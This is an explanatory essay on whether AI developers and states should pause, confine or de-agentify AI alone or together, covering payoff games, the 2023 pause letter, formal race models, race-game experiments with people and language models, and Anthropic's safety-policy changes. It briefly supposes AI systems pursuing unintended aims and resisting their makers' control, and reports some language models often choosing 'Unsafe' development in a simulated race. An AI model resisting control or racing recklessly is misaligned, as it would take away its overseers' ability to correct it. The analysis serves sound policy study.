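# Unilateral versus coordinated adoption of AI pauses, confinement and non-agentic designs

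## Pausing, confining and removing agency, alone or with rivals

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train more capable AI systems every year, and many researchers and some of the companies' own leaders think such systems could cause a catastrophe. A system might pursue aims its makers never intended and resist their control. A small group might use one to seize power, or a state might attack a rival to stop it from building one first. A developer or government that fears these outcomes can pause development, confine its systems, or build systems that do not pursue goals. All three have drawbacks, and competitors who carry on as before may undo the benefit.

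### The three strategies

A pause is a halt to training or deploying more capable AI systems, either for a set time or until a condition is met. Pacing is a milder measure that lets capabilities keep growing, but slowly enough for safety work to keep up.

Confinement means limiting what an AI system can reach or do, or who may use it. For example, a developer might block the system from accessing the internet or spending money, or offer it only to vetted customers. Blocking internet access helps even when the system itself misbehaves. Vetting customers keeps criminals from using the system, but it does little about a system with unintended aims, because a vetted customer can accidentally let it act on those aims.

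Both kinds of confinement fail if someone steals the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because the thief then decides what the copy may do and for whom. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, wrote that AI companies probably stood at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five means holding off the best-resourced states. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is their term for AI agents at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain.)

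The remaining strategy is to build AI systems that are not agents, meaning that they don't pursue goals by taking actions over many steps. A non-agentic AI answers questions or makes predictions, without goals of its own or actions in the world. A weather service works this way when it forecasts a 70% chance of rain and leaves a couple to decide whether to move their wedding indoors. Yoshua Bengio has proposed a non-agentic system called Scientist AI, which would explain observations and give probabilities for statements. Developers can combine the strategies, for instance by pausing the training of new models while selling confined access to old ones.

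### Alone, on condition, or together

AI developers and states can pause development, confine AI systems or build them without agency, either alone or with rivals. A unilateral measure is one that a developer or state takes whatever the others do. A conditional commitment is a promise to act only if named rivals act too, usually in a way that someone can check. In coordinated adoption, several parties take a measure together on common terms, which can range from an informal agreement to a treaty with inspectors. Defection means continuing to race, openly or in secret, while others hold back.

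The choice matters because a developer controls only its own share of the danger. In a hypothetical race among five developers, each with an independent 10% chance of causing a global catastrophe, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If one developer holds back and cuts its own chance to 2%, the overall risk falls only to about 36%. If all five do the same, it falls to about 10%.

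The small gain from acting alone is easily lost. If the other four developers react by hurrying, and the risk from each rises from 10% to 12%, the total risk returns to 41%. Acting alone reduces risk more when the developer is far ahead of the rest and its systems account for most of the danger, and more still if others copy its example.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) argues that a company that spends less on safety can develop faster, which improves its expected place in the race and worsens its rivals', giving them a reason to cut their own safety spending. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but a race to the bottom on safety is not the norm in their industry. Askell and her coauthors think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and customers penalize drug companies for their failures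 to a degree that AI companies do not yet face.

### Two games

Game theorists use payoff tables to distinguish situations in which restraint is hopeless without enforcement from those in which trust is enough. The prisoner's dilemma is of the first kind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use it to set out the view of people who favour racing. The first number in each cell is developer A's payoff and the second is developer B's. The order of the payoffs matters more than their size.

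| | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains itself | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

The 4 stands for winning the race, which on this view could bring lasting dominance over everyone else, and the 0 stands for being dominated. If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back too and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 2 by racing. A does better by racing in both cases, and the same is true for B. Both therefore race and get 2 each, though they would get 3 each if both held back. Mutual racing is the only equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own.

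A promise does not help here, because it does not change the payoffs in the table. A does best by racing whether or not it believes B's promise of restraint.

A penalty for racing can help, and the table shows how large it has to be. If a developer that races loses *f* points, racing yields 4 − *f* against a restrained rival and 2 − *f* against a racing one. When *f* is below 1, racing is still the better choice whatever the rival does. When *f* is between 1 and 2, restraint is better only if the rival is also restrained. When *f* is above 2, restraint is better whatever the rival does. If a developer might escape detection, *f* is the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught, so a 3-point penalty imposed one time in four counts as 0.75, which is too small to change anyone's choice.

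That middle range has the structure of a stag hunt, named after two hunters who can bring down a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. In numbers:

| | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains itself | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If its rival holds back, A now gets 3 by holding back too and only 2 by racing. If its rival races, A still does better by racing, which gets it 1 instead of 0. Both holding back and both racing are therefore equilibria, and which one the players reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

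Askell and colleagues give a formula for how much trust is enough to make restraint rational. Let *p* be the probability that A assigns to B's restraint. Restraint is rational for A when its expected payoff, given *p*, exceeds that of racing. In the stag hunt this means 3*p* > 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so *p* must be above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma the condition is 3*p* > 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so no amount of trust makes restraint rational, because *p* would have to be greater than 2.

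According to the formula, cooperation becomes easier with more trust, and also when mutual cooperation has a better outcome, mutual defection has a worse one, betraying a cooperative rival gains less, or being betrayed loses less. If the payoff for restraining oneself alone rises from 0 to 0.5, for example because the restrained developer can catch up quickly, the trust that A needs in the stag hunt drops from a half to a third.

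Even in a stag hunt, a promise to hold back is not enough assurance. A developer that intends to race gets 2 if its rival holds back and 1 if the rival races, so it would make the same promise as an honest developer to persuade the rival to hold back. Evidence of what a developer is actually doing is more reliable.

### Which game describes AI

Nobody has measured these payoffs. In *GT-HARMBENCH*, a test of how language models behave in strategic dilemmas, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) treat races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as stag hunts. They also had a language model match several hundred AI risks involving more than one actor to six standard games. Each risk fitted three games on average, so the choice of game depends a lot on how one describes the situation.

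Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute the payoffs that favour racing. They argue that a race raises the chance of a catastrophe that would also strike the winner, and that the prize is doubtful because rivals can steal or copy models or sabotage the leader's data centres. They therefore lower the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1 and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. Racing is indeed no longer strictly dominant, but the revised game is not a stag hunt, because racing ties with restraint against a restrained rival (3 and 3) and beats it against a racing one (1 and 0). A self-interested developer with any doubt about its rival would still race. Their case therefore depends mainly on a further claim, that a country's own restraint, along with diplomacy and perhaps deterrence, makes its rival less likely to race. They take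 no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race.

AI developers may face a deadlock, which is bleaker than a prisoner's dilemma because the players have no common interest in restraint. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) contains a race game in which each round, taken alone, is a deadlock, because two reckless players earn 2 points each and two careful ones only 1. But the danger builds up over the race, which can give the players a common interest in restraint. Over the whole game, two careful players can expect 59 points each, and two reckless ones 68 points each multiplied by their chance of escaping disaster. Care is therefore better for both if the risk of disaster exceeds about 13%, although recklessness still earns more points in every round. Two developers who disagree about the size of the risk may also disagree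 about whether there is anything to negotiate.

Real rivals also meet repeatedly, which Askell and colleagues point out makes cooperation easier. Players can reward restraint and retaliate against defection, and a repeated prisoner's dilemma can come to resemble a stag hunt. They add that very rapid AI progress would make the contest more like a single round. Outside enforcement has worked in at least one dangerous industry. American nuclear operators inspect one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which observers generally rate above Responsible Care, the chemical industry's comparable programme. The nuclear scheme may work better because a government regulator backs it and can impose sanctions.

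### Four questions for any measure

The games suggest what to ask about any act of restraint, whether by a company or by a state.

1. Whose risk does the measure lower? A company that stops training lowers the chance that its own next model does harm. Its rivals' models are as dangerous as before, unless the measure also changes what the rivals do.
2. What does it cost the adopter? The price may be revenue, staff or military position. Often it is part of the adopter's lead, the time a follower would need to reach the leader's present capability.
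3. How soon do rivals cancel the effect? If a company withholds a dangerous capability and a competitor releases the same thing four months later, the world has gained four months. Their value depends on what people do with them.
4. Can others see that the adopter keeps to it? A visible halt can reassure a rival in a stag hunt, and an agreement with penalties needs someone who can detect a breach. Askell and colleagues warn that where terms are vague, there may be no clear line between keeping an agreement and breaking it.

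### The open letter of March 2023

The first prominent test of a pause was an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month, for at least six months. The letter called for a public and verifiable pause that included "all key actors", and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange a pause quickly. Labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols for outside experts to audit. More than 30,000 people signed within a year, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

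The signatories asked for coordinated adoption, so nobody had to go first. But they proposed no penalty for developers who carried on and no way to assure each developer that the others were complying. Fortune (2023) noted in its report on the letter's release that the letter did not explain how verification would work.

The heads of the leading labs replied much as the payoff tables would predict. *Google CEO won't commit to pausing A.I. development* (Mollman, 2023) quotes Sundar Pichai's answer to the suggestion that he could simply email his engineers and tell them to stop: "But if others aren't doing that, so what does that mean?" Pichai saw no effective way to pause without governments. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, similarly told the journalist Mallaby (2026), in *The Infinity Machine*, that only the signatories would have stopped, that China would not have, and that no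 one would have monitored the pause. He added that a pause could make matters worse, because chips would keep improving during a ten-year moratorium and far more people could afford to join the race when it ended. This last objection is strong against a long halt in training that leaves hardware alone, but much weaker against a six-month pause.

Others objected to the moratorium itself. The computer scientist Andrew Ng, one of the critics Fortune (2023) quoted that week, called it "a terrible idea". He argued that only governments could enforce a moratorium and that they should not halt technologies they do not understand.

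No general pause followed. Google (2023) launched PaLM 2 in May, within the six months, and announced that a more capable successor, Gemini, was "still in training". It released Gemini that December, and Hassabis presented it in *Introducing Gemini* as Google's most capable model yet, with leading results on many benchmarks.

SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April that the letter lacked "most technical nuance about where we need the pause", but also that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. On that point OpenAI, the leader, was doing roughly what the signatories wanted, for its own reasons. But it had made no binding commitment, and its rivals had only Altman's word to rely on.

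Musk had founded a new AI company on 9 March, before signing the pause letter, according to a business filing described in eNCA's *Elon Musk forms X.AI artificial intelligence company*. By July, he had acquired thousands of Nvidia processors for the project, Fortune (2023) reported. This did not strictly breach the proposed pause, which applied only to systems above GPT-4, so a newcomer could have spent the whole six months catching up while respecting it. The pause would have held back OpenAI and its closest followers, and helped everyone behind them by narrowing the gap.

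The episode is weaker evidence against coordination than it looks. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, that an immediate pause had never seemed likely and that the main aim was to make people feel safe discussing a slowdown. The letter had more success with that aim. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) credits it with helping to make deep fears about AI respectable, and in the following months the White House obtained voluntary safety commitments from technology companies. Anthony Aguirre, who organised the letter, called those commitments far too weak. A year after the letter, Aguirre (2024) wrote in *The Pause Letter* that the companies had if anything sped up, and that lawmakers would have to impose safety on them from outside.

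## A mathematical model of two firms that can race or pause

Real developers repeatedly decide how fast to go and can watch what their rivals do, but a payoff table gives each of them only one choice. Several economists and AI researchers have therefore built mathematical models of the race.

### Safety as a cost

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the first formal model of an AI race. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team randomly receives a capability between 0 and μ, then picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins, so precautions lower a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

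A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, the team does not mind who wins. If *e* is 1, it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. All teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it, so it gains ε*se*/μ. It also loses ε/*n*, because its lower safety matters only if it wins. The gain and loss are equal at *s* = μ/(*en*). If μ is at least *en*, every team chooses complete safety.

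The ε/*n* term is why more teams make the race more dangerous. When ten teams are racing, a team that cuts corners has only a one in ten chance that its carelessness will affect the outcome.

Knowledge of rivals can also raise the danger. With *e* = 1 and μ = 2, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
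| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team has a reason to take more risk if it knows it is weak, or if it is leading and sees a rival close behind. But extra teams make the race safer if teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking, because only weak teams then take risks, and they rarely win against many rivals. Teams that know everyone's capability can also be safer than teams that know only their own, if capability matters little and enmity is low.

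These teams choose their precautions only once, so the model cannot represent a conditional pause, in which a team slows down, sees whether the others follow, and speeds up again if they don't.

### Adding time

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress, so two years at full speed add two units. A firm that pauses keeps its capability and can restart at any time.

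The safety threshold is the highest capability that carries no risk, given the state of alignment research and of the institutions that have to cope with AI. It rises at a constant speed *g*, between 0 and 1, whether the firms race or pause. If *g* is 0.5, the threshold rises half as fast as a racing firm's capability.

The risk of disaster depends only on how far the more capable firm is above the threshold, so a second firm at the same level adds no danger. At or below the threshold, there is no risk. Above it, disaster occurs at a rate λ, called the hazard, which may jump at the threshold and never falls as the distance grows. A hazard of 0.1 a year means roughly a 10% chance of disaster within the year. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

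Before any disaster, a firm with capability *A*ᵢ whose rival has capability *A*ⱼ earns profits at the rate exp(α*A*ᵢ − β*A*ⱼ). Its own progress raises its profits at rate α, and the rival's progress lowers them at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. They care only about profits, and they discount future profits at a rate *r*.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies. A racing firm always goes at full speed. What a pacing firm does depends on where it stands:

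- If the firms are level and on the threshold, it advances at speed *g*, along with safety, and the hazard stays at zero.
- If they are level and somewhat above the threshold, it pauses until safety catches up. If they are very far above it, the wait costs too much and the firm races.
- If it is behind, it races until it draws level.
- If it is ahead, it waits for the follower, either at once or after running on for a while, unless racing forever pays better.

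### Three regions

Which of the strategies can last depends on how the hazard compares with two cutoffs. If the hazard grows with distance from the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh use an effective hazard, the constant hazard that would give the firms the same value from a race starting at the threshold.

| Effective hazard | Strategies that form an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Only racing |
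| From (1 − *g*)(α − β) to (1 − *g*)α | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Only pacing |

A firm that races instead of pacing goes faster by 1 − *g*. If both firms do this, their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β), which is the lower cutoff for the hazard. If one firm does it while its rival's path stays the same, the first firm's profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)α, which is the upper cutoff.

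### A worked example

Let α be 0.4, β 0.2, *g* 0.5 and *r* 0.3, with time in years and a constant hazard above the threshold. The cutoffs are then 0.1 and 0.2. Both firms start on the threshold and earn profits of 1 a year.

If both firms pace, each firm's profits grow at 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 a year. Discounted at 0.3, they are worth 1/(0.3 − 0.1) = 5. If both race, profits grow at 0.2 a year and the hazard λ is effectively added to the discount rate, so they are worth 1/(0.3 − 0.2 + λ) = 1/(0.1 + λ). Pacing is therefore worth more to both firms when λ exceeds 0.1.

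With a hazard of 0.05, racing is worth 6.7 and pacing 5, even though racing carries a 39% chance of disaster within ten years. The firms accept that chance because they count only their own profits and heavily discount future ones. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms gave any weight to the harm to everyone else.

With a hazard of 0.15, racing is worth only 4, so both firms would rather pace. That alone does not stop one of them from racing. Suppose each had to choose one speed and keep it forever:

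| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 5, 5 | 2.2, 6.7 |
| A races | 6.7, 2.2 | 4, 4 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If A races while B keeps pacing, A's profits grow at 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 a year, which cancels the discount rate, so A's payoff is 1/0.15, or 6.7. B's profits do not grow and B faces the same hazard, so its payoff is 1/(0.3 + 0.15), or 2.2.

If B can respond by racing the moment A pulls ahead, A never builds a lead and gets 4 instead of 6.7. A does better by pacing, which gives it 5. The firms can also use a blunter rule, which game theorists call a grim trigger, where each firm paces as long as both have always paced and races forever once either has raced. B would carry out that threat, because against a racing rival it gets 4 by racing and 2.2 by pacing. But two firms that expect each other to race will both race, as in a stag hunt.

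Two heads of AI companies have described their position in similar terms. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes Demis Hassabis at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, he answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, agreed that this would be better for the world but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

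The firms must also stop early enough. With a hazard of 0.15, two evenly matched firms will wait for safety to catch up only if they are less than about 0.5 units above the threshold, a gap that safety closes in a year. If the gap is larger, the forgone profits and the danger during the wait outweigh the benefit, and both firms prefer to keep racing.

### Slowing down alone

A follower that pauses does not change the hazard, which depends only on the leader. In the worked example, the follower's profits shrink by about 18% a year if it pauses while the leader races. Its pause may even do harm, because a leader willing to wait for its rival would have to wait longer, which makes waiting less attractive.

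A leader that pauses can lower the hazard, but only until the follower catches up. Suppose the leader is 0.4 units above the threshold and one year ahead of the follower. The threshold rises to the leader's level after about ten months. The leader can then advance with the threshold, and the follower catches up about five months later. For those five months the hazard is zero instead of 0.15, which avoids about a 6% chance of disaster. If the follower then keeps racing, the hazard returns, and the leader has lost its whole lead.

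If the leader is instead 0.6 units above the threshold and only half a year ahead, the follower passes the leader after six months, when the threshold is still 0.35 units below them both. With a constant hazard, the pause has not reduced the danger at any point. A leader's pause helps in this model only if its lead lasts longer than the threshold takes to reach the leader's level, or if the hazard falls noticeably as that gap narrows.

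Fudenberg and Koh give an example with a rising hazard in which the leader starts on the threshold with a small lead. If the leader races at once, it gets 0.3448 for each unit of its current profit rate. If it slows until the rival catches up and both then race, it gets 0.3396, only about 1.5% less. A purely self-interested leader therefore races. If the rival were also willing to pace after catching up, the same slowdown would lead to lasting safety. Whether the leader benefits from slowing down depends on what the rival does after catching up, which the leader cannot determine alone.

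Above the upper cutoff, a leader on the threshold gains by slowing down even if its rival is certain to race, because the hazard it avoids would cost it more than the profit growth of (1 − *g*)α it gives up. In the worked example, the hazard must exceed 0.2, or roughly an 18% chance of disaster a year. Few developers that keep training can believe their risk is that high, so a firm that slows down alone probably does so for reasons other than profit.

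### Progress that rivals cannot see

So far, the model has let each firm see its rival's capability immediately. But AI companies use their newest models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh add a lag *L* between developing a model and deploying it, and let rivals see only what a firm has deployed. A firm that breaks from pacing can then race undetected for a time *L* and build a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before its rival responds.

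In the worked example, with a hazard of 0.15 and a lag of *L* years, breaking away is worth 6.67 − 2.67 × exp(−0.15*L*). This value is 4 with no lag, about 4.4 with a lag of one year and 5.4 with a lag of five. Pacing is worth 5, so it survives only if the lag is shorter than about 3.1 years. With a hazard of 0.11, just above the lower cutoff, the longest lag pacing can survive is about six months. Pacing fails at any lag if the hazard is below the lower cutoff, and can survive any lag if the hazard is above the upper one.

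Firms can therefore gain by committing to reveal their internal progress. Fudenberg and Koh suggest using embedded evaluators, meaning outside assessors with ongoing access inside a company, such as staff of the nonprofit METR.

This seems to contradict *Racing to the Precipice*, in which knowledge of rivals increases the danger. The results differ because teams in that 2013 model can use the knowledge only to decide how much risk to take, whereas the firms here can use it to detect and punish cheating.

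Knowledge can also give a firm a reason to wait for its rival to stop first. In *Racing to Ruin*, published two months before the model with pacing, firms can only stop permanently, and news of a stop reaches the rival after a random delay. Fudenberg and Koh show that if the news is slow enough, two firms may race until disaster, because neither expects its rival to respond to its own stop in time.

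In a further version of the model, each firm is unsure whether its rival would ever stop. In one example, the hazard is very high and each firm sees only about an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop. The firms can still stop together on a known date if each takes more than about 2.3 periods, on average, to learn whether the other has stopped. If they learn sooner, this arrangement fails because each firm would rather carry on until it sees the other stop. Stopping first and counting on the rival to follow becomes worthwhile only when the average delay falls below about 0.6 periods. A modest improvement in monitoring could thus make an agreement harder to reach, while a large one would help.

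### People and language models in a race

These models assume that firms respond to each other. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Domingos and Han tested whether people do. They paired people online, each playing a company, and analysed data from 338 of them. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and had a higher payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won 100 points, and players who tied shared them.

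Only a player who finished first, alone or tied, could suffer a setback, which wiped out all their earnings. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum probability of 10%, 60% or 90%. With the 60% maximum, a winner who had always chosen Unsafe had a 60% chance of losing everything they had earned.

The researchers had preregistered the hypotheses that a higher maximum risk would make people more careful and that a person's general appetite for risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither. People chose Unsafe about equally often under the 60% and 90% maximums.

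The rival's last move was the best predictor of whether a player chose Unsafe. Among players who were level with their rival and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 80% higher if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. The evidence on falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is weaker. After a round in which both had chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead was associated with about 26% lower odds of choosing Unsafe. This result was barely statistically significant, and no longer significant when the researchers left out the player's first move. It did not hold for players who had just chosen Unsafe.

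The findings about the rival's move and the players' positions all came from exploratory analysis after the registered hypotheses had failed, and they do not establish cause. Still, the tendency to speed up when a rival does is the deterrent a pacing agreement needs, though it would also keep a race going.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) repeated the game with seven language models in August 2026. People chose Unsafe 56% of the time over the first five rounds.

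| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

The seventh model, Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, fell between the other two Gemini models. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average but reacted little to its rival's last move, which was the strongest predictor of what people and Claude Sonnet 5 chose. The two GPT models tested in races of three to five players did not choose Unsafe steadily more often as the number of players grew. GPT-5-nano chose it in 16% of its moves with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five.

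It is doubtful that the models were reasoning about the race at all. Changing the prompt's description of how much the company's executive liked risk moved the rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. Pham and colleagues also checked how well a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, understood the game. It recalled the rules 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. This model was not one of the seven compared, so the check does not show how well those seven understood the game.

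Neither experiment tests the main claim of Fudenberg and Koh's model, that fear of a shared disaster can hold firms back. In the game, a setback hurts only the player who took the risks, so a reckless rival can harm a careful player only by winning the prize.

### How far the assumptions matter

Pacing is harder to sustain with more than two firms. If a firm has five rivals and thinks each is 90% likely to honour a pause, the chance that all five do is only 59%. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, more of those resources go into speed. Beyond a critical market size, firms race even though they expect the result to be worse for them than no AGI at all. The Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three researchers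 work, explains that a rival's disaster would hit such a firm anyway, so it may as well try to win.

Having many firms does not rule out coordination, however. In *Racing to Ruin*, firms that immediately see when another firm stops never exceed a certain level of capability, and a footnote extends this result to any number of firms.

The models disagree more about what one firm can achieve by itself. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, a firm that credibly commits to a slower, safer course should induce its competitors to slow down too. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a rival that expects a race overtakes the slow firm when conditions fall between the two cutoffs. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) reaches an intermediate result, using a model of three labs that each choose how much computing power to spend on research. If one lab slows to the pace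 that would suit all three, the others slow only part of the way, and much of the benefit is lost.

In Gan's model, labs under a common rule take 69 months to make the progress they would make in 18 months of racing, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 4%. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario as inputs, so the size of the gap is only illustrative. The more useful result is that a common rule achieves far more than one lab's restraint.

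The model assumes that a disaster harms both firms equally, which gives each a reason to care about the other's speed. If an accident ruined only the firm that caused it, for example through lawsuits, its rival might even profit. The model also assumes that only the leader creates danger, which understates the value of a follower's pause. If every developer of a dangerous system adds its own chance of catastrophe, a follower that stops removes its share of the risk.

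The model also assumes that both firms know the hazard and where the threshold lies, which real developers do not know. Inspecting data centres would not settle a disagreement about either.

Finally, safety in the model advances at the same rate whatever the firms do. If safety researchers need ever stronger AI models to study, a slowdown could hold back their work too. If *g* drops from 0.5 to 0.25 in the worked example, pacing is worth 4 instead of 5, the cutoffs rise to 0.15 and 0.3, and firms that face a hazard of 0.12 go back to racing.

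If firms instead put what they save into safety and *g* rises to 0.75, the cutoffs fall to 0.05 and 0.1. At a hazard of 0.15, racing is then no longer an equilibrium, and pacing no longer depends on trust. To raise *g* from 0.5 to 0.75, a lab would have to learn one and a half times as fast, which Gan assumes requires quadrupling the share of its computing power that goes to safety research.

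## Company safety policies that depend on what rivals do

In the models, a firm limits its pace because it expects its rival to respond to a breach. Real AI companies have published some of their intended responses in their safety policies. In these policies, a company names capabilities it considers dangerous, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, and describes the safeguards it plans to have once its AI systems reach them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote their policies voluntarily and can change them. All three have also addressed the possibility that competitors take less care.

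### Anthropic's promise of 2023

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before a complete rewrite, describes the original as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep risks "below acceptable levels". In effect, Anthropic promised to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind capabilities, until they caught up.

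Anthropic could always revise its safety policy, and it had warned that it might withdraw key commitments if other developers did not keep to similar ones.

Anthropic also loosened some details well before it changed the promise itself. The policy sorted safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels, and Anthropic had committed to define the tests for each level by the time it built models of the level below. In March 2025 it dropped that commitment, saying that capabilities do not naturally come in discrete levels. In May it narrowed its level 3 security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model.

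When Anthropic released Claude 4 Opus that month, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company might have abandoned one of its earliest promises. Anthropic's web page on the policy's history did not highlight the change, but a marked-up PDF linked from the page covered it. A rival would have had to follow edits like this to know whether Anthropic was keeping its promises.

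### The rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped the company's promise to pause regardless of what other developers did in version 3.0, on 24 February 2026. Version 3.4, from July, gives a collective action problem as the reason, since the total risk depends on every developer. If one paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

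The policy now has one list of what Anthropic expects to do regardless of other companies, and another of what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk reliably low. Anthropic says it will promote the industry list but cannot commit to following it alone. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, points out that the old policy presented some of these recommendations as unilateral commitments.

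The gap between the lists widens as models become more capable. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic expects to meet the industry standard on its own. The standard is far higher for AI that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research. A developer should be able to argue strongly that not even a state-backed team could cause a catastrophe with the model or its stolen weights, that no employee, including the chief executive, could bypass the controls, and that the model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself.

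Anthropic's plan for that stage consists mostly of projects, including ambitious security research, logs of all critical development work, which AI systems would search for problems, and regular alignment assessments. The company promises to do this work but does not guarantee how safe the result will be. It calls the goals in its published safety roadmap public goals, not hard commitments. In October 2026 it promised another policy framework, on the pace of development, by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

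Coordination could make safeguards less demanding by reducing the number of parties a company has to defend against. Anthropic thinks the most capable models need security at roughly level four of five on a scale from the research institute RAND, strong enough to hold off the most dangerous thieves. But it would not count developers or states as threats to one another's model weights if all of them were subject to a credible safety regime.

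### Anthropic's commitments about competitors

In an appendix to the policy, Anthropic makes three commitments that depend on its competitors:

| What Anthropic knows | What it will do |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | Delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
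| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make such an argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, and delay until it can |
| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

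Anthropic promises to use its lead for safety if it is well ahead. It also promises to be careful if all its competitors are, like a player in a stag hunt who cooperates when they trust the others to do the same. It has made no commitment to delay in the most dangerous case, when a careless competitor is close behind.

Suppose Anthropic judges the risk from the whole industry to be high, but goes ahead partly because its own systems add little to that risk. It must then publish a comparison of its models and safeguards with its competitors', the benefits it sees in continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If that reasoning plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps oversee the company, must both approve the risk report.

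Anthropic also says it would strongly consider pausing in cases that the appendix leaves out. In April 2026, it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought appropriate (Anthropic, 2026). Every company has that freedom, so rivals learn little from the clarification about what Anthropic will do.

These commitments require Anthropic to delay only if it has clear or strong evidence about its competitors, so it can carry on when in doubt. It admits that it will often lack the information. Suppose there are five relevant competitors, each with a 90% chance of being careful, and Anthropic could confirm a careful competitor's conduct 80% of the time. If these chances are independent, it would have the evidence it needs on any one competitor 72% of the time (0.9 × 0.8), but on all five only about 19% of the time (0.72⁵). With two competitors, the figure is 52%.

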